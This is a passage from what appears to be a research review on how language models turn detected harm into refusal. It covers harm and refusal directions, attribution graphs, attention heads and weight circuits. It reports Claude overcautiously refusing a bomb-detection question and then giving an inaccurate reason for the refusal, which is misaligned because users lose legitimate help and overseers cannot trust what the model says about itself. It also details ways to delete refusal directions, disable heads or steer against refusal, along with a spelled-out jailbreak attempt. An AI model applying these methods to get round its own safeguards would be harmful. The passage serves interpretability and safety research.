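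Qwen provides the clearest case of harm without refusal. Adding the residual for hate raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points, but in a separate test it made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The residual for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless requests. With about 100 prompts, 7.1% is only about seven refusals, so the contrast depends mainly on the hate result. Across categories, residuals that produced more harm judgments also tended to produce more refusals, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94. We would expect this if detected harm usually contributes to refusal.

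### How far apart are the two directions?

Translating a harmful request can also get it accepted, because many models refuse a request in English but answer it in another language. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied this with 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless twin, in English and five Indian languages. They tested Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before answering. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialized subnetworks, or experts.

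Kompella and Mahajan computed the harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and the refusal direction from cases where the model refused or complied. The cosine similarity between the two directions was at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer. For individual languages, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.15 at layer 11, in the middle of the network. The harm direction was nearly the same across languages at that layer, with a similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages.

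They conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm. This is probably partly right, but the harm signal was stronger in English, where its direction was about one and a half times as long as in any of the other languages. Weaker detection in those languages may therefore explain part of the gap.

A cosine near zero is less striking than it sounds, because two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. For the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson gives 0.012 as the cosine expected by chance. For random directions that vary in the same way as real activations, 95% of the cosines are below 0.07. A cosine of 0.10 therefore means that two directions have little in common, but not that the model keeps them apart.

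The cosine also depends on how researchers construct the directions. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at a later position. The cosine was 0.977 when both directions came from the end of the instruction. The high value was almost unavoidable because the prompts used to compute the two directions overlapped in that second comparison.

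Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. Both directions came from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, so the usual confound between harmfulness and refusal could have made them look more alike than they are.

Chua and colleagues avoided much of this problem with a second pair of directions, taken from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. They got the model to answer harmful prompts by removing its refusal direction, which filled the table's cell for harmful prompts that the model accepts. They then compared refusals with harmful answers to isolate refusal, and harmful answers with benign ones to isolate harm. These directions also overlapped at layer 12 and had separated by layer 27, and the same pattern appeared in five model families.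 The overlap may occur because the middle layers carry a harm signal from which the model has not yet computed a separate refusal signal.

### Can a separate harm signal still cause refusal?

Wollschläger and colleagues found that two refusal directions can be perpendicular at one layer and still affect each other at later layers. Park and colleagues observed the same effect for harm. Adding a category residual at one layer usually made later activations align more with the general harm direction, and the increase was larger than when they added random perpendicular vectors.

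Adding the harm direction could also make Sarvam-30B refuse. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful requests that the model had answered and added the direction at layer 10 for every token it generated. The model then refused 65% of them but only 4% of the harmless requests. A random vector of the same length produced refusals about 13% of the time. The refusal rate depended heavily on the layer. In a separate sweep, it was 93% at layer 8 and 29% at layer 14.

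Adding the harm direction in a single pass did not make the model refuse. It made a refusal word more likely when read from the activations at layer 10, but this effect had vanished by the last layer. Adding the refusal direction succeeded in at most one of five attempts. The direction that best separated refusals from compliant replies was therefore poor at causing refusals, unlike the one Arditi and colleagues found in other models.

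The refusal signal itself grew mainly in the late layers. In the last layer, the experts pushed toward refusal and attention pushed against it. When the researchers halved the attention output there, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and became modestly worse at predicting ordinary text. They found a similar opposition between experts and attention in the late layers of a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. But that model does not write out its reasoning, so they could not use it to test whether refusal builds up during generation. Kompella and Mahajan also regard the near-perpendicular directions as model-specific.

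By contrast, *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even very strong positive steering along its harm-recognition direction did not make refusal more likely. The results may conflict because "the harm direction" refers to different things. A model can have several signals related to harm, and only some of them may feed into refusal. Qwen's residual for hate seems to be a signal that mostly does not feed into refusal, since it changed many harm judgments but caused almost no refusals.

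## What information does the refusal decision use?

Only some of a model's harm-related signals seem to lead to refusal, so "the request is harmful" may be too loose a description of what triggers it. Refusal could depend on something narrower, such as a short list of dangerous topics, or on a harmless feature that often accompanied harmful requests in training, such as an odd spelling. In either case, we could not reliably predict when the model would refuse from its general understanding of harm.

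### Tracing one refusal backward

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew attribution graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product alone, but it declines to advertise the combination because mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Neither word is alarming by itself, so to refuse, the model has to combine both words with a fact about chemistry.

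Claude's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the computation back from the word "I". The main steps were:

1. Features for individual words activate on "cleaning", "bleach" and "ammonia". Other features register that a human has made a request and that an assistant is about to answer.
2. Features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals activate.
3. These contribute to a group of features for harmful requests from a human.
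4. The harmful-request features activate features for an assistant refusing, which in turn promote the "I" that opens a refusal.

In a side branch of the graph, the danger features promote features for warning the user, but the refusal and assistant features inhibit these warning features. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training pushed Claude so strongly toward its standard apology that the apology displaces a warning that would otherwise be appropriate.

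The researchers tested this account by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself. Suppressing the danger features weakened the refusal features, and Claude wrote the advertisement. It eventually added a warning, because the researchers had not intervened on the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its reply. When they suppressed the harmful-request features, Claude didn't refuse immediately, but it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement. Suppressing the features for the human and the assistant made it give a warning immediately.

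The safety announcement is probably the most informative of these results. Claude still knew that the mixture is dangerous, and this knowledge still shaped the reply, but it no longer led to a refusal. Knowledge of a danger is therefore one input to the refusal decision, and it can also affect the reply separately from that decision.

These experiments have limits. The researchers set the features to negative values two or three times as large as their normal activations, a stronger intervention than deleting them. Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present cases where the method succeeded.

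### From particular harms to harmful requests in general

The graph for "How do I make a bomb?" starts differently from the cleaning-products graph, but its later steps are similar. Features for "bomb" combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for requests about dangerous weapons, and then harmful-request features.

A graph for a single prompt can't show whether this pattern is general. Lindsey and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly features influence one another across many prompts, then traced the connections back from a harmful-request feature to features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail. The features for particular harms mostly activate on ordinary text like the base model's pretraining data, while harmful-request features respond to many kinds of harm, typically when a human in a dialogue asks for something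 inappropriate.

Based on this, the researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model many separate categories of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general harmful-request features, which trigger refusal. They add that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This is weak support, because such text contains few refusals, so a dictionary trained on it might miss refusal features that the model has. At the general stage, several dozen features were consistently influential across 200 varied harmful prompts, and they fell loosely into several groups by meaning.

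Two studies of smaller models also found that representations of particular harms influence refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressing features for harmful content lowered the probability that a reply would open with "I" by 0.71 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing random features lowered it by only 0.06 and 0.04.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a write-up of a short research project, made Gemma-2-2B refuse harmless requests. The researchers calculated which early features would most increase the later refusal signal, and added them one at a time to the activations on the user's prompt. Gemma normally explains how to get a client to pay for a service. With a feature for scams added, it instead declined to explain how to scam people. A feature for infectious disease made it refuse to help with a laboratory experiment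 on bacteria, and one for sexual content made it refuse to suggest a strategy for hugging someone.

Some of the influential features had no obvious connection to harm, such as one for forms of the verb "pursue" on the hugging prompt and one for medical care on the bacteria prompt. Features for social gestures and farewells pushed the model away from refusing the hugging prompt, so the signal seems to depend on signs of innocence as well as danger. These results may not be typical, because the researchers wrote only three prompts and chose them all to be close to the border between refusal and compliance.

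Evidence about when the parts form comes from OLMo-3 7B, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training. Reblitz-Richardson found that directions separating moral from neutral text had nearly reached their final base-model position by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them there. But the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction computed from the same harmful and harmless prompts in the base model. That is about twice a strict chance baseline, so fine-tuning seems to have built most of the refusal direction.

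That result is compatible with the finding by Arditi and colleagues that harmful prompts already align with the refusal direction in base models, because a direction can separate two sets of prompts quite well even if it differs greatly from the direction that separates them best. Fine-tuning could therefore train the model to use an existing harm signal and still represent the result along a mostly new direction.

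### A safety question that Claude refused

General harmful-request features can also activate when the request isn't harmful. Anthropic's April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary findings, describes an attempted jailbreak that spelled "bomb" as "B O M B" and told Claude 3.5 Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Claude refused, and the researchers expected it to have done so for the same reason it refuses the normally spelled question.

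The graph contained no features specifically for making a bomb. Its features for "bomb" connected directly to the harmful-request features, and the word "make" had very little influence.

If "make" hardly matters, replacing it with a harmless verb should not change the outcome. The researchers replaced it with "detect", and Claude still refused. It also refused the short question "How do I detect a B O M B?", though it answered with sensible safety advice when "bomb" was spelled normally. An attribution graph led to this discovery about Claude's behavior. A tester who saw only the original refusal would probably have concluded that Claude had recognized a request for bomb-making instructions.

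The graph did not show why the spelling mattered. One of the "bomb" features promoted several harmful-request features, but it can't be the whole cause, because it was more active on the normally spelled detection question, which Claude answered. When the researchers traced the earliest harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached *error nodes*, the graph's correction terms, which nobody can interpret.

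Anthropic's researchers speculate that the spelling resembled jailbreaks Claude had learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would support this. If they are right, evidence that the user is trying to trick the model helps trigger refusal. Suspicion of trickery is often reasonable, but trickery is different from harm, and here the suspicion led to the wrong answer.

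Claude's stated reason was also wrong. When asked how to detect a bomb, it replied that it does not give advice about "creating" explosives or weapons. A graph for the word "creating" suggested that Claude had already begun to refuse and then combined the topic of bombs with the need to name something it would refuse to do. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying "bomb", Claude instead declined to help with "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups". When they suppressed the features for refusing, it correctly named "bomb detection". So the stated reason depended partly on the refusal it was supposed to explain.

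As with the refusal to discuss yoga, the reason a model gives for refusing is poor evidence of the condition that triggered the refusal. This also applies to the experiments on Gemma, even though the refusals closely matched the added features. That adding the features caused refusals at all is stronger evidence than the match.

The names researchers give to features can mislead in a similar way. When Anthropic tested one of the harmful-request features on short prompts, the feature reached 78.8% of its reference maximum on "How do I make a bomb?" and 78.2% on a question about what is in *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a book known for its instructions on explosives. A feature for bombs was more active on a username containing "bombay" than on "How to make a bomb". Both features had looked more specific in the standard set of examples, which was too narrow to reveal these other uses.

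### What the user says they will do

Refusal can also depend on the user's stated purpose, even when the question stays the same. The November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

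Claude still appeared to represent which answer was correct. A feature that marks correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The harmful purpose thus affected whether Claude gave the answer but did not remove the information about which answer was correct.

Suppressing one feature reduced this withholding and restored accuracy to 93%. That feature normally activates when the model detects harm and offers a safer alternative. Suppressing a harm-detection feature on the correct answer had no such consistent effect. Anthropic's researchers think the harm assessment may be spread over more features and layers than the response it triggers.

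They also found that a feature for users listing medical symptoms interacts with the response feature in a similar way. Claude usually declines to diagnose such users and tells them to see a doctor. Someone asking about a rash has no harmful purpose, so this response too may be triggered by several conditions that share a mechanism.

### How much moral knowledge affects refusal?

The Claude experiments identify some of the information behind particular refusals, but they don't measure how much relevant information the model had and didn't use. Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure this in OLMo-3 by comparing refusal with moral judgment.

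The first ingredient is a *moral subspace*, a set of directions along which activations differ between morally loaded and neutral text. For example, a morally loaded sentence might describe someone returning extra change a cashier gave them by mistake, while its neutral counterpart describes someone counting their change. Researchers can rank the directions by how much of this variation they capture, then study the first one alone, the first three, and so on up to 16.

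The method also uses request twins, which have similar wording but call for different treatment, such as asking for help to embezzle an employer's funds and to manage them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching between the twins and measured the effect with two readouts at the template token where the model is about to reply. The readouts were the activation's projections onto the refusal direction and onto a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments.

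The *transfer* for a readout r is

$$R_r(k)=\frac{\text{change in } r \text{ from patching only the top } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change in } r \text{ from patching the full difference}}$$

A transfer of 1 would mean that those k directions carry all the information about the twins that affects the readout, and a transfer of 0 would mean that they carry none of it.

In an invented example, two twins differ by 2 units in harm, 3 in unfairness and 6 in something outside the moral subspace. The refusal readout is harm plus the outside part, so the full patch changes it by 8. The judgment readout is harm plus unfairness plus a third of the outside part, so the full patch changes it by 7. Patching harm alone gives a transfer of 2/8 = 0.25 for refusal and 2/7 = 0.29 for judgment. Patching unfairness as well raises judgment to 5/7 = 0.71 but leaves refusal at 0.25, because the refusal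 readout does not depend on unfairness.

OLMo-3 gave a similar pattern at layer 16 of 32:

| Moral directions patched | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Patching a single harm direction instead gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, and patching random directions produced almost no transfer. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and not on the wider moral content that affects moral judgment.

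The single direction in the first row captures 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral text, yet patching it changes neither readout much. As with the probes for deception and counting, information can be easy to read but have little effect.

### How strong is the evidence for a narrow condition?

The refusal figures come from only 42 pairs of requests. In a related comparison, Reblitz-Richardson estimates the difference between judgment and refusal transfer at 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. The interval includes zero, so the two readouts could depend equally on moral content. About 140 pairs would be enough to determine whether they do.

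The evidence for the plateau itself is stronger. At 16 directions, the 95% interval for refusal transfer is 0.13 to 0.41, well below the judgment figure of 0.66, though this comparison ignores uncertainty in the judgment figure. Refusal transfer also leveled off in both batches of pairs, the original 23 and a further 19. But both analyses used the same pairs for the judgment figures, so the second batch was a new test of only the refusal curve.

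Even if the plateau is real, harm explains only part of the result. The harm direction reproduces about a third of the effect of the full patch, and about three-quarters of the effect comes from outside the 16 moral directions. The experiment does not identify the rest, which could include other aspects of harm or particular topics and words that differ between the twins, similar to the features for bleach or bombs in Claude.

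An ablation experiment suggests that moral judgment and refusal are not fully separate in OLMo-3 either. Removing the judgment direction at one layer raised the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 74%. All the changes were from answering to refusing, and removing random directions changed no outcomes. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether this happened because judgment feeds into refusal or because the removed direction was close to the refusal mechanism for some other reason.

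The gap between OLMo-3's refusal transfer and judgment transfer also varied by layer, and was much smaller at layer 12 than at layer 16. At layer 12, refusal transfer was 0.43 and judgment transfer was 0.53.

### Why the answer differs between model families

Llama-3.1-8B does not show the same narrow dependence. At layer 12, Reblitz-Richardson measured a refusal transfer of 0.85 and a judgment transfer of 0.79, so the moral subspace carried most of what mattered to both. The harm direction alone gave 0.59. OLMo-3's refusal transfer at the same layer was much lower, at 0.43, but the gap between refusal and judgment transfer differs less between the two models than the layer 16 figures suggest.

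Reblitz-Richardson tested whether Llama's apparent use of moral content could just be a richer harm signal, since harm may take several directions to represent. A set of four harm directions captured 21% of the part of the moral subspace that drives Llama's refusals, while four directions for positive and negative sentiment captured 24%. This broader harm signal therefore doesn't explain the result, although one constructed differently might.

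Removing refusal gives independent evidence that Llama differs from OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B. Deleting one refusal direction from the weights of OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B eliminated their refusals of a set of harmful requests and left their accuracy on moral judgments within the range that random deletions produced. In Llama, the same deletion only reduced refusals from 90% to 47.5%, and it lowered moral-judgment accuracy from 75% to 60%, while random deletions left accuracy at about 75%. We would expect this if refusal and moral judgment share more of their computation in Llama than in the other two models.

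The result for Qwen is unresolved. Its refusal transfer was 0.54, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction alone, so its refusals seem to depend on more than a single harm signal. But the gap between judgment and refusal, measured on only 19 pairs, was 0.12, with an interval that includes zero (−0.04 to 0.25). The evidence for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational. While the model writes out its reasoning, its refusal direction is more similar to harm (cosine 0.49) than to other moral content (0.13).

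OLMo-3's refusal decision probably uses less than the model understands about a request, since moral content that affects its judgments seems to have little effect on its refusals, but the size of the gap is uncertain. There is no good evidence of such a gap in Llama. Claude's refusal of the bomb-detection question may be a different kind of case, because it seems to have depended partly on something unrelated to the harmfulness of the request.

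Models may learn similar things about harm in pretraining, and the differences between families may come from their safety training. Park and colleagues provide some support for this. They ranked 11 categories of harm by how strongly each category's own signal made a model judge harmless requests harmful, and the rankings were very similar in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Rankings of the same signals by how often they caused refusals were less similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. For instance, the signal for adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

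This evidence is far from conclusive because it covers only 11 categories and three models. The models Reblitz-Richardson compared also differ in size, how they split text into tokens, and whether they write out their reasoning, as well as in their safety training. Any of these differences could affect which information reaches the gate, and perhaps whether a decision to refuse can be reversed later. To find out how much the safety training matters, researchers could give copies of one base model different kinds of safety training and repeat the rank sweep on each.

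## Where in the network does detected harm become a refusal?

Researchers disagree about how much of a network helps turn detected harm into a refusal. If a few attention heads or a short run of layers are mainly responsible, disabling them should stop the model from refusing, whereas disabling any one component should hardly matter if hundreds each contribute a little. There is good evidence for both views, partly because the studies measure different things.

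### A search for one important head

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a localized gate. Its main experiments used Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads, and 120 pairs of political questions. Each pair matches a question that is sensitive in China with a similar one that is not, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. The condition in these experiments is therefore political sensitivity, not harm.

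The first method was direct attribution, which estimates how much each head directly raises the score of refusal words relative to the first word of an ordinary answer. The heads with the largest estimated effects were mostly near the output.

In the second step, Frank subtracted five times each candidate head's component along a direction that separates sensitive questions from matched ones, which reverses the signal instead of just deleting it. Frank then measured whether this made the answer to the matched question more likely after the sensitive one. A head in layer 22 had the largest effect, closing 8.8% of the gap.

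The third step was interchange patching on the ten heads that ranked highest in the second. Let ℓ(p) be how unlikely the matched question's answer is after prompt p, measured as the average negative log-probability per token. For a sensitive question s, its matched control c and a head a, Frank computed

$$N = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, a \leftarrow c), \qquad S = \ell(c;\, a \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)$$

where the arrow means that the head's activation comes from the other question's run. N (necessity) is how much of the difference between the questions disappears when the head behaves as it does on the control. S (sufficiency) is how much of the difference appears when only this head behaves as it does on the sensitive question.

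A head in layer 17 had the strongest combination of N and S, at 1.13% and 0.34% of the full gap ℓ(s) − ℓ(c). These effects are small but unlikely to be noise, since none of 10,000 randomized versions of the data produced a combination as strong. The head ranked only 292nd by direct attribution.

The layer-17 head attends mostly to the sensitive word on sensitive questions, and it attends to punctuation on matched questions. The later heads Frank tested attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so they seem to strengthen an existing signal. Frank calls the layer-17 head a gate and the later ones amplifiers. "Trigger head" is a clearer name for the layer-17 head, because the later heads are also part of the gate.

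If the later heads depend on the trigger head, removing it should weaken them. When Frank set the trigger head's output to zero, the direct contributions of five of six later heads fell, and the sixth head's contribution rose. In a smaller test on 20 pairs, removing the trigger head weakened the later contributions by 10.5% on average. Removing random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average and by 7.7% at most.

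### How a small contribution can have a larger effect

The trigger head directly supplies less than 1% of the output signal, but it can still matter through its effect on other heads. For example, if it adds 0.05 to a refusal score and ten later heads add 1 each, its direct share of the 10.05 total is about 0.5%. If removing it also cuts each later head's contribution by a tenth, the score falls by 0.05 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.05, or about 10%. This is a larger drop than removing any one later head would cause, which would be 1 if the later heads don't affect one another.

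That is still far from full control, and there is reason for caution about the evidence from Qwen3-8B. The interchange test scores the answer to the matched question. An answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen Square whether or not the model refuses, so a head that only carries the topic might also score well. The removal test is less prone to this problem because it uses refusal words.

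The other reason is that Qwen3-8B rarely refused. Automated judges counted refusals on 9 of the 120 sensitive questions, 8 of them about Tiananmen Square. In another run, two human raters counted 22 and 44 refusals.

### From internal signals to refusals

The same search found a trigger head in layer 13 of both Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. These heads had larger effects than the one in Qwen3-8B, with an N of 3.4% in Phi and 8.4% in Gemma. Removing them weakened three of five later heads in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

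Frank then tested whether disabling heads in Phi-4-mini changes what it writes, this time with safety prompts. People who did not know which heads were disabled judged 33 replies per condition:

| Heads disabled in Phi-4-mini | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The trigger head | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten top-ranked heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
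| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Phi-4-mini refuses almost as reliably when its trigger head is disabled. Stopping most refusals required disabling a group of heads in different layers, which is better evidence for a distributed gate than for a localized one. Disabling 26 heads stopped fewer refusals than disabling ten, possibly because some heads suppress refusal, so disabling them makes the model more likely to refuse. Frank didn't test disabling ten random heads, so it's unclear how much of the drop in refusals is specific to the chosen heads.

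In Gemma-2-2B, removing the trigger head weakened later heads, but intervening on a large group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30. An intervention that changes internal signals therefore may not change whether the model refuses.

### What changes in larger models

Frank also screened nine more models without testing whether later heads depend on the selected one. The twelve models came from six labs and had between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. Frank does not specify whether the nine screens used political or safety prompts. Four pairs of models from the same generation give some idea of what changes with size:

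| Smaller and larger model | Largest effect of weakening one head (nats per token) | N of the head selected by interchange | Depth of that head in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% | 50% → 90% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) and Phi-4 (14B) | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% | 33% → 79% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% | 47% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% | 89% → 99% |

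In every pair, weakening the most influential head had less effect in the larger model. The effect shrank by a factor ranging from about 1.3 in Qwen3 to about 57 in Qwen2.5. This could be because larger models spread the computation over more heads, because they have more backup components that compensate when one head changes, or because the screen picked less important heads.

The last possibility is a concern. The head selected in Qwen2.5-72B is in the final layer, so it has no later heads to trigger. In Llama-3.3-70B, one screening method picked a head in layer 77 and another picked one in layer 26. In Llama-3.2-3B, the selected head changed from one in layer 13 to one in layer 27 when Frank used 120 prompt pairs instead of 16. These screens show that single heads have measurable effects in large models, but they are weak evidence that each model has a trigger head like the one in Qwen3-8B.

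### A short run of layers

A gate can involve many heads and still occupy a small part of the network's depth. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the individual weights behind four abilities: refusing harmful requests, detecting harm, explaining why a request is harmful, and producing harmful text. They scored each weight w by

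$$I = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where L is the model's loss on examples of the behavior, which is low when the model finds those replies likely. Setting w to zero changes L by roughly −I, so a negative score marks a weight that supports the behavior. The researchers set the most important of these weights to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

They localized refusal to a small range of consecutive layers, while the weights for producing harmful text were spread more broadly over the network. The refusal result fits a localized gate but doesn't establish one. If a signal passes through a series of layers, damage to any short stretch may be enough to interrupt it, even if other layers also help produce the refusal.

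Harmful text depends on very few weights, scattered through the model. Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks by zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Zeroing weights they had found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful text depend on some of the same weights. Zeroing the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect.

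The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks. They sometimes refused to do either, but could do both when the researchers wrote the start of the reply for them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of the harmful output, so most of the underlying knowledge had survived.

Damaging a model's ability to refuse left its ability to produce harmful text largely intact, and vice versa. When the researchers zeroed the weights used to produce harmful text, the models went back to refusing, even after the researchers had begun a harmful answer for them. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often wrote incoherent text. Producing a harmful answer therefore requires more than the absence of a refusal.

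This separation seems to develop during safety training. Across OLMo-3 7B checkpoints, harmful output became separable from useful abilities, independently of refusal, only once preference optimization began. Models also differ in how cleanly the weights separate. Zeroing these weights made some models refuse harmless questions about finance more often, which suggests that some of the weights normally suppress refusal.

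### Connections before and after the refusal direction

Another way to measure size is to count connections. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) treated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to a later component. They split the graph at layer 15, where they had found an effective refusal direction, and looked for the edges that matter on each side.

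For the part before layer 15, they compared a normal run on harmful prompts with one in which they deleted the refusal direction at every layer. They ranked 260,956 edges by how much each contributed to the difference, and tested the top 3,000 on 64 new prompts:

| Condition | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Normal run | 93.8% |
| Refusal direction deleted at every layer | 6.3% |
| Direction deleted, but the 3,000 edges keep their normal values | 95.3% |
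| Normal run, but the 3,000 edges take their values from the deleted run | 20.3% |

About 1.1% of the edges are thus enough to restore refusal after the deletion, and replacing their values removes most of it.

They then tested whether these edges affect refusal through the refusal direction. Ablating the edges lowered the average log-odds of refusal from 4.94 to −9.73, while ablating random sets of edges left it above 4.5. With the edges still ablated, they restored one number at each prompt token, the layer-15 activation's coordinate along the refusal direction. This raised the log-odds to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the drop.

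The deleted run differed from the normal one only because Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu had removed the refusal direction, so putting it back should repair much of the difference. This makes the recovery less surprising, so they present it as recovery from a specific intervention, not as an account of how a harmful request normally produces the refusal signal.

After layer 15, 8,000 edges (4.1% of the candidates) carried most of the effect of steering. Steering against refusal lowered the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. The refusal rate still fell to 9.4% when steering could act only through these edges, and blocking them prevented any drop. Without steering, the model may use other edges.

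Searching separately on either side of the refusal direction also found a smaller circuit than searching the whole network directly. With the two-part circuit of 10,699 edges, 90.6% of replies were still refusals, compared with 51.6% for a circuit of the same size from the direct search. A connected circuit from the direct search needed 21,605 edges to reproduce the internal refusal signal about as well as the two-part circuit. This supports the idea that much of the refusal computation in Qwen2.5-7B passes through one direction in the middle of the network, even if many components feed into it.

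### Many heads in OLMo-3

The clearest evidence for a distributed gate comes from OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head adds to the refusal direction at the template token where the model is about to reply. The largest contributor, a head in layer 16, supplied 11.7% of the heads' total. The top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. The feed-forward layers (the MLPs) also contributed, supplying 38% of the signal at that position.

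None of the top ten heads mainly carried harm or moral content. The cosine similarity between what they carried and the harm direction was at most 0.26, and one of the ten pushed against refusal. OLMo-3 therefore does not seem to have a single head that copies a harm signal into the refusal decision.

This doesn't rule out a trigger head, because Reblitz-Richardson counted only direct contributions. The trigger head in Qwen3-8B ranked 292nd on a similar measure, and a head in OLMo-3 that worked mainly through other heads would be just as easy to miss. Frank ran the interchange test on only ten of 1,152 heads, so that search could not have shown how many others matter.

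### Where in the text the signal appears

The gate's location also depends on token position. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied activations from harmful prompts into similar harmless ones and checked whether the model began to refuse. In one example, they copied activations from "How to make a bomb?" into "How to make a cake?" in Qwen2.5-3B.

Copying activations at positions before "bomb" has no effect, because a transformer processes each token using only the text up to that point, and the prompts are identical until then. Copying the activation at "bomb" itself causes refusals even in early layers, but that is almost the same as changing the word. The question mark is more informative because it is the same token in both prompts. Copying its activation has no effect in the early layers but causes refusals in the middle ones, so by then attention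 heads must have moved information about the bomb to the question mark's position.

Across 40 pairs of prompts, copying activations had the strongest effect just after the harmful word and a weaker effect at later positions, where it worked in deeper layers. Hu and colleagues also used 160 pairs to compare the token after the harmful word with the final token of the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying three layers of activations caused refusals in over 60% of cases at the earlier token and about 30% at the final token. When they copied six tokens at once, the final position worked about as well as the earlier one, probably because the prompts were so short that the six tokens included the earlier position.

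The researchers conclude that the model decides to refuse just after the harmful word. Their experiment shows that activations there are enough to cause a refusal, but those activations might only represent the harm, which later computation turns into a decision. In the bomb example, the question mark is also the last token of the user's instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused. Both results fit if the harm signal is strongest soon after the harmful word and the model turns it into a refusal over the following tokens.

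### Differences in method and differences between models

Some of the disagreement is about whether to count heads, layers or edges. In OLMo-3, the ten heads that contributed most to the signal were all in layers 11 to 16, so a signal can come from many heads and still form within a short run of layers. However, Reblitz-Richardson measured the signal at layer 16, which excluded later heads from the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, 3,000 edges are a small share of the connections in the first half of the model, but they could involve most of that half's few hundred heads. The same circuit can therefore look compact when researchers count edges and distributed when they count heads.

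The prompts may also matter. Frank identified the trigger head in Qwen3-8B using political questions, while the OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B results come from harmful requests. Nobody has shown that Frank's head contributes to refusing a request for bomb-making instructions.

Other differences appear even when the methods are similar, and these more likely come from the models. In an automated test of 30 replies, disabling 26 heads in Phi-4-mini reduced refusals from 30 to 18, while the corresponding intervention in Gemma-2-2B prevented only one refusal. Feed-forward layers supplied 30% of the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B and 38% in OLMo-3.

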